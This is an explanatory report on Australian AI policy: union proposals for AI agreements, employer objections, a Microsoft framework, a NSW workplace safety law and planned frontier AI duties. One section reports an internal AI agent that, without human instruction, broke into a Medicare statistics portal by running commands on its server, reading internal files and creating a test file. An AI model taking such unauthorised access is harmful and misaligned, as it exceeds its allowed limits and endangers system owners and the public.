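The same committee did want some AI-specific rules. It recommended that organisations disclose their use of AI to workers, that workers have a right to an explanation, and that no system make a final decision without human oversight, especially in human resources. It also recommended consultation on workplace surveillance and a ban on selling workers' personal data.

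### Whether consultation makes AI more productive

Mitchell argued that workers would accept AI more readily if it did not threaten their jobs, and that "productivity gains from AI are realised when workers are involved and protected". He said research supported this, but the ACTU did not name any studies.

The United Workers Union was more specific, citing OECD research as showing that new technology meets less resistance and increases output when employers consult staff first, but it gave no figure for the increase. Even if firms that consult do better, the reason may be that well-managed firms are more likely both to consult and to choose good software. A convincing test would compare similar workplaces that introduced the same system with and without consultation.

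The union also reported that about 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for traditional IT projects, and that 55% of British executives who had replaced workers with AI later regretted it. These figures are reasons to be careful with AI, but they are weaker evidence for consultation because neither compares employers that consulted workers with those that did not.

The Australian parliamentary committee heard about a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, covering more than 20,000 European managers in firms that use algorithms to manage staff. The harm to wellbeing from losing autonomy and variety at work possibly outweighed the gains in efficiency. This supports designing jobs well, and workers might help with that, but the study did not measure the effect of consulting them.

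The most persuasive evidence is about how consultation could help. A home-care worker whom the union's submission calls Anna described clients who became distressed when a carer arrived at a different time than they expected. Anna often spent five to ten minutes calming them down. Some clients saw five different carers in a week, which made it harder to notice when a client's health was declining. The software reduced travel costs but did not account for these problems, and Anna's employer could have learned about them by asking. One worker's account cannot show how common such failures are.

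Employers partly accept this argument. The Business Council told the committee that failing to consult would "naturally" affect a company's performance and reputation. If that is right, employers already have a reason to consult, and the need for compulsion is less obvious. Mitchell answered that good employers do consult, and that the agreements would protect them from competitors that don't. The home-care example gives another reason for compulsion, because much of the harm from a bad roster falls on clients and staff. None of this evidence shows that requiring agreement works better than requiring consultation.

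### The claim that one job in three is at risk

The ACTU also warned that one in three Australians could lose their job to AI by 2030. The Nightly linked the claim to a report by the non-profit Social Policy Group, which found Australians more vulnerable to mass job losses than workers in comparable countries "without immediate intervention". More than 14 million people are employed in Australia, so one in three would be nearly five million.

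The people described as "at risk" will not necessarily all lose their jobs. AI may be able to do part of a job without replacing the person, and the Productivity Commission pointed out that lower costs can increase demand for a product and so for the workers who make it.

Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, cited a more reassuring figure in a September 2025 speech, the Treasury's *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025). Jobs and Skills Australia had estimated that 87% of current jobs are more exposed to augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the work, than to automation. The ACTU's figure could still be right, because a job that is more exposed to augmentation can also be at some risk of automation. Augmentation itself could also lead to job losses, because an employer whose staff each get more done may decide it needs fewer of them.

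The House committee found too little data to confirm or dismiss workers' fears of displacement. The one-in-three figure is too uncertain to justify a particular law, but it is reasonable to ask an employer what will happen to its own staff, and the proposed agreements would at least require it to answer.

### The employers' objections

Innes Willox of Ai Group called the proposal "another layer of red tape" that would stifle innovation and undermine productivity, according to *ACTU's AI ultimatum sets stage for showdown at productivity summit* (O'Neill, 2025). He objected most strongly to a system that "lets unions determine whether and in what ways" industry can adopt AI. That description is fair if there is no way to break a deadlock, but the ACTU proposed agreements with the workforce, which is not always the same as the union.

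Willox also thought it wrong to use public money to favour businesses that make deals with unions. The funding penalty would leave companies that depend on government contracts little choice but to agree, but it would have no effect on those with no government income. Any pressure on them would have to come from another sanction under the new Act.

Business groups had raised similar objections to the House committee's milder recommendations in February 2025. Andrew McKellar, ACCI's chief executive, said the committee had ignored "the realities faced by businesses", according to Information Age's *Employers push back against AI workplace rules*. Accounting Times' *Future of Work report 'unbalanced and impractical'* (2025) reported that ACCI and the Business Council thought the recommendations would give unions a disproportionate say over AI. ACCI had told the inquiry that the workplace tribunal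 should not interfere with an employer's right to manage its business.

The delay the agreements would cause depends on what counts as new AI, since software companies may update their products many times a year. The ACTU's outline had no exemption for minor tools or small firms. Read literally, it could require a café with four employees to negotiate before using a chatbot to write its menu. Small firms are already slower to adopt AI. In early 2025, 33% of firms with up to four employees used it, compared with 82% of those with 200 to 500, according to National AI Centre figures that the Productivity Commission cited.

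The ACTU could answer much of this objection by limiting the agreements to systems that affect jobs, pay, hours, discipline or surveillance, and by letting one agreement cover later updates. It would then have to decide who judges whether a system has such an effect, a problem section 205 already has. The objection to sharing control would remain, because the proposal is meant to give workers power over a decision that employers now make alone.

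### The September 2025 symposium

Two weeks after the Economic Reform Roundtable, the ACTU held a symposium on AI at Parliament House with the Centre for Future Work and a University of Melbourne research centre on employment law. Nurses, bank employees, actors, rideshare drivers and software developers described how AI was changing their work. By then the ACTU had softened its demand. Its release, *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025), called for safeguards requiring employers to "consult" before introducing AI. The unions still wanted AI agreements with the same guarantees, but the release did not say that employers must reach one first, and it did not repeat the funding penalty.

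Three members of the government spoke. Leigh came closest to the unions' position, saying that consultation and collective bargaining "must cover algorithmic management and technological change". In his *Speech at the ACTU Symposium on 'Seizing the Opportunities of AI'*, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, wanted unions "at the top table" but also "fast adoption". He said regulation required precision, and he did not commit the government to AI Implementation Agreements.

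### The agreement with Microsoft

On 15 January 2026, about a month after the government published its National AI Plan, the ACTU signed a voluntary framework agreement with Microsoft Australia. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Unions reach deal with tech giant on AI and workers* that the agreement is not legally binding.

Microsoft described the agreement as "a statement of shared intent". The company and the ACTU agreed to share information about AI, create ways for workers' views to influence the design and use of AI systems, and work together on public policy and skills. Microsoft would help train union leaders and staff. The two would consult each other in good faith if a dispute arose. They also planned to choose industries for pilot projects over the following year.

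A separate memorandum of understanding with three unions covers Microsoft's own employees. It recognises their right to join a union and have it represent them, and affirms the rights of workplace delegates, according to the ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers' Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mitchell called these commitments a first for a global technology company in Australia and urged other large employers to do the same.

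WSWS, which opposes both the unions' leadership and the Labor government, criticised the framework for placing no limit on job cuts and noted that Microsoft had cut more than 15,000 jobs worldwide in 2025. Its description of the deal as a pledge to suppress workers' opposition goes well beyond the published commitments. But it is right that the framework doesn't limit job cuts, and job security was the first guarantee the ACTU had wanted in an AI Implementation Agreement.

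The framework also does not bind Microsoft's customers. If a call centre installs Microsoft's AI assistant, its workers might get training through a union, and Microsoft might hear their complaints about the design. But the employer's duty to consult them would still come from its enterprise agreement or award.

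## Which rules bind AI developers and which bind employers

The unions wanted rules for the companies that build AI models and for the employers that use AI to manage staff. By early December 2026 the federal government had promised compulsory duties for a small group of developers but had not yet legislated them. The state parliament of New South Wales passed the main new law for employers.

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and monitor how it behaves in training, but it has no way of knowing that a warehouse has used the model to set a work pace that injures people. The warehouse can find out that the pace is injuring people, although it may not be able to see why the software set it. The mandatory guardrails would have put duties on both the developer and the warehouse. Since dropping them, the government has dealt with developers and employers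 separately, and has moved much faster on developers.

### From the National AI Plan to the AI Standards

The government had abandoned the guardrails by the time it published the National AI Plan in December 2025, New Kerala reported. It had also given up on an AI Act like the EU's and relied on existing law and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Under the plan, every organisation that develops or uses AI is responsible for dealing with the harm it causes, and the government promises to "introduce targeted laws where needed", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. This is close to the Productivity Commission's advice, though "where needed" is easier to meet than the Commission's last-resort test.

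Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, announcing a set of AI Standards that he expected Parliament to legislate early in 2027. His release, *AI in Australia's interests*, is mostly about infrastructure. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, cut their electricity use when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. Albanese also promised to protect artists' work and set up an Office of AI in his own department. The release sets out no safety duties for companies that develop the most capable models.

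Ministers added five priorities later that month. They would consult on privacy reform, examine consumer law, develop a framework for the government's own automated decisions, and legislate a "digital duty of care" requiring AI companies to design their products to be safe. The fifth priority was AI safety at work. The legal scholar Henry Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but described most of the priorities as old initiatives that the government had put off for months or years.

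### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

A security breach had already happened by then, but the government did not know about it. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, was researching medical spending without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

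The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, this was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without a human telling it to.

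OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

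A duty to report incidents quickly would have addressed the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email. To shorten the nearly two months before OpenAI documented the breach, the law would also have had to make the company monitor its agents closely. The government also needed to improve its own handling of such reports.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review on 24 September. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered, among other things, whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were adequate to deter AI-driven cyber incidents. This closely resembles the gap analyses the Productivity Commission had wanted, but it followed an incident.

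### The duties announced in November

On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
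6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

None of these duties is law yet. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that the government had already established the regulator, but according to *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (Xinhua, 2026), legislation must first create it. The regulator would then enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, and Parliament could still amend or delay it.

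Several of the duties, including those on risk management, security and accountability, resemble guardrails that the government had abandoned a year earlier. The main addition is the rapid reporting of incidents to the government. The guardrails would also have required organisations to tell people when AI made a decision about them and to let them challenge it. The November list has no similar requirement and covers far fewer companies.

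The new duties are AI-specific, so the Commission would want to know why existing or technology-neutral law was not enough. Its objection about duplication is weaker here, because the Medicare breach was a mild case of loss of control, a risk for which the Commission had named no existing law. The rapid review may have found a gap in the law, but outsiders cannot check because the government published the review's recommendations without its findings.

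#### The review's recommendations

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, though some only ask it to think about a change. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes three of the most important:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases where a model misbehaves.
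- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reporting of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company could commit the offence if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

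Recommendations 3 and 4 conflict somewhat, since a company may be more willing to report a near miss if the report cannot be used against it. The government has gone further than the review on reporting by promising to make it compulsory, but it has made no such promise on the criminal offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thought the people running AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

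OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach. Reporters asked Albanese whether the breach would have broken the proposed rules, and he did not answer directly. OpenAI's delay in reporting seems inconsistent with a duty to notify rapidly. Whether the breach itself would have been unlawful depends on how strictly Parliament defines adequate security controls.

It may also be difficult to enforce rules against companies that train their models overseas. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the supply chain for frontier AI. Arabia wanted to attract AI training to Australia and considered copyright licensing the main obstacle.

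### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

New South Wales was the first Australian jurisdiction to give employers specific duties about digital work systems, according to Rose (2026), in *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations*. Its parliament passed an amendment to the state's Work Health and Safety Act on 12 February 2026 to create these duties. A digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

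A NSW business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that a digital work system does not put workers' health and safety at risk, according to OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*. A new section, 21A, covers systems that allocate work. Shadow AI Watch lists the dangers as excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, invasive surveillance and discriminatory decisions. McCabes' *NSW Regulates WHS Risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (2026) reports that the state's work safety minister, Sophie Cotsis, gave similar reasons for the bill, including the intensification of work and the psychological risks of automated decisions.

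The law also expands the rights of safety entry permit holders, typically union officials, who may enter a workplace to investigate suspected breaches. Ashurst, a law firm, advised employers to expect union officials to use the new powers and to watch for guidelines from the state's safety regulator. The powers could help with one of the unions' main complaints about consultation, that workers often don't know enough about a system to dispute it.

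The law has passed, but its main duties take effect only when the state government proclaims a start date. The government had not done so when Shadow AI Watch described the duties.

The law falls between AI-specific and technology-neutral regulation, because it names AI but its definition also covers a simple formula that divides shifts among staff. Employers already had a general duty to keep workers safe whatever tools they used, so the Commission might ask why the amendment was necessary. The amendment may address one of the four gaps the Commission described in its final report, where a law covers a harm but is unclear about AI.

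### The federal forum on AI at work

The federal government has been slower to regulate employers. In its July priorities, it promised legislation on the digital duty of care, but for AI safety at work it relied on a forum of government, employers and unions. The Attorney-General's Department said workplace safety was one of five priorities the forum had agreed on. The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, leads this work, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*, and has reportedly ruled out a union veto over AI.

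It could still settle on earlier consultation or a right to an explanation, neither of which gives workers the final say. The AI Standards might also help workers, since SBS reported in July that they would cover workplace rights. But all six duties announced in November apply to frontier AI companies, and very few Australian employers are likely to be one.

### What the unions have obtained

The ACTU strongly welcomed the November announcement. McManus had left about ten weeks earlier, so *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* sets out the organisation's positions under Melissa Donnelly. Joseph Mitchell, again speaking for the ACTU, congratulated Albanese and said the Medicare breach showed that large AI companies could not be trusted "to do the right thing".

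The ACTU wanted regulatory protections to be "a precondition of AI frontier training in Australia". Parliament could meet this demand by passing the AI Standards before any such training begins. A licensing regime, in which each company needed permission before training a model, would be stricter, but the six duties do not include a licence. Arabia put attracting training to Australia first, because she thought the regulator could not work without it.

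McManus spoke about jobs and paying creators at the 2025 Roundtable, so the demand for conditions on training frontier AI models should not be credited to her.

| Union demand | Who would be bound | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislated AI protections and a regulator | Developers and employers | Announced for frontier AI companies; bill planned for 2027 |
| Protections in place before frontier training in Australia | Developers | Possible if the bill passes in time; no licence announced |
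| A duty to identify and reduce the risks of AI at work | Employers | Passed in New South Wales for health and safety, with the start date left to proclamation |
| An enforceable agreement before AI is introduced | Employers | Not adopted; a federal forum is working on AI safety in workplaces |

On the day of the announcement, Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while accelerating its use of AI. The ACTU's release also pointed to job losses at the banks NAB and ANZ and the software company Canva. None of the six duties would have applied to Qantas, which uses AI but does not develop frontier models. The ACTU therefore kept asking for workers' rights that deal with the "harmful deployment" of AI, including its use to cut jobs and intensify work.

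### A rostering system under each set of rules

Suppose a parcel depot in Sydney with 60 staff buys a program that writes the weekly roster and measures how quickly each person sorts parcels. A small Australian software firm built the program on a frontier company's general-purpose model. Managers will use the speed scores when deciding whom to discipline. One sorter, a single father, starts getting shifts at 5 a.m., before his children's school opens.

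The Productivity Commission's test advises governments on when to make law, so it would require nothing of the depot. Officials would first ask whether the program adds a risk of serious harm that a supervisor with a stopwatch would not, who can reduce that risk, and whether employment, safety and discrimination law already deal with it. Meanwhile, the depot would follow existing law. Its enterprise agreement or award would probably require it to consult staff about the new rosters, but might not cover the speed scores. If officials found a gap in the law, the Commission would prefer a rule limiting unsafe work rates, whether a program or a supervisor set them.

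Under the 2024 guardrails, someone would first have had to decide whether the program was high-risk. It probably would have been, since the speed scores affect discipline and the industry department had given rosters that ignore caring duties as an example. The software firm would have had to test the program and certify that it complied before selling it. The depot would have had to manage the program's risks, keep records and make sure a person could overrule it. The father would have learned that AI wrote his roster and been able to challenge it. But the depot could have installed the program without his agreement and without consulting him any more than existing law required.

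An AI Implementation Agreement would give the staff influence before their employer introduced the program. Besides the guarantees the ACTU listed, they could try to negotiate a ban on using the speed scores for discipline, or a rule that parents get two weeks' notice of early shifts. If the talks failed, the employer might have to delay the program. No law requires such an agreement, but the staff can already bargain for the same terms, as the Woolworths warehouse workers did.

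Once its duties start, the New South Wales law would require the depot to check whether the program endangers anyone, including whether the target speed causes injuries, whether the roster leaves enough time to rest, and whether the monitoring is so close that it harms people's health. The duty applies for as long as the depot uses the program, so it would cover a software update that raised the target, even one too small to count as a major workplace change. The father's position is less certain, because an early shift that upsets his childcare does not necessarily endanger his health. The shift might involve discrimination, though, which Shadow AI Watch lists among the dangers. The law would not stop the depot from cutting jobs if it did so safely.

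The announced federal duties would not apply to the depot, or to the software firm unless it was itself a frontier AI company. The company that made the underlying model would have to secure it, manage serious risks and let independent experts evaluate it. Those experts might discover that the model can break into a government website, as OpenAI's agent did. They would be much less likely to discover that a Sydney depot had set its sorting target too high, because the depot chose the target after the developer released the model.
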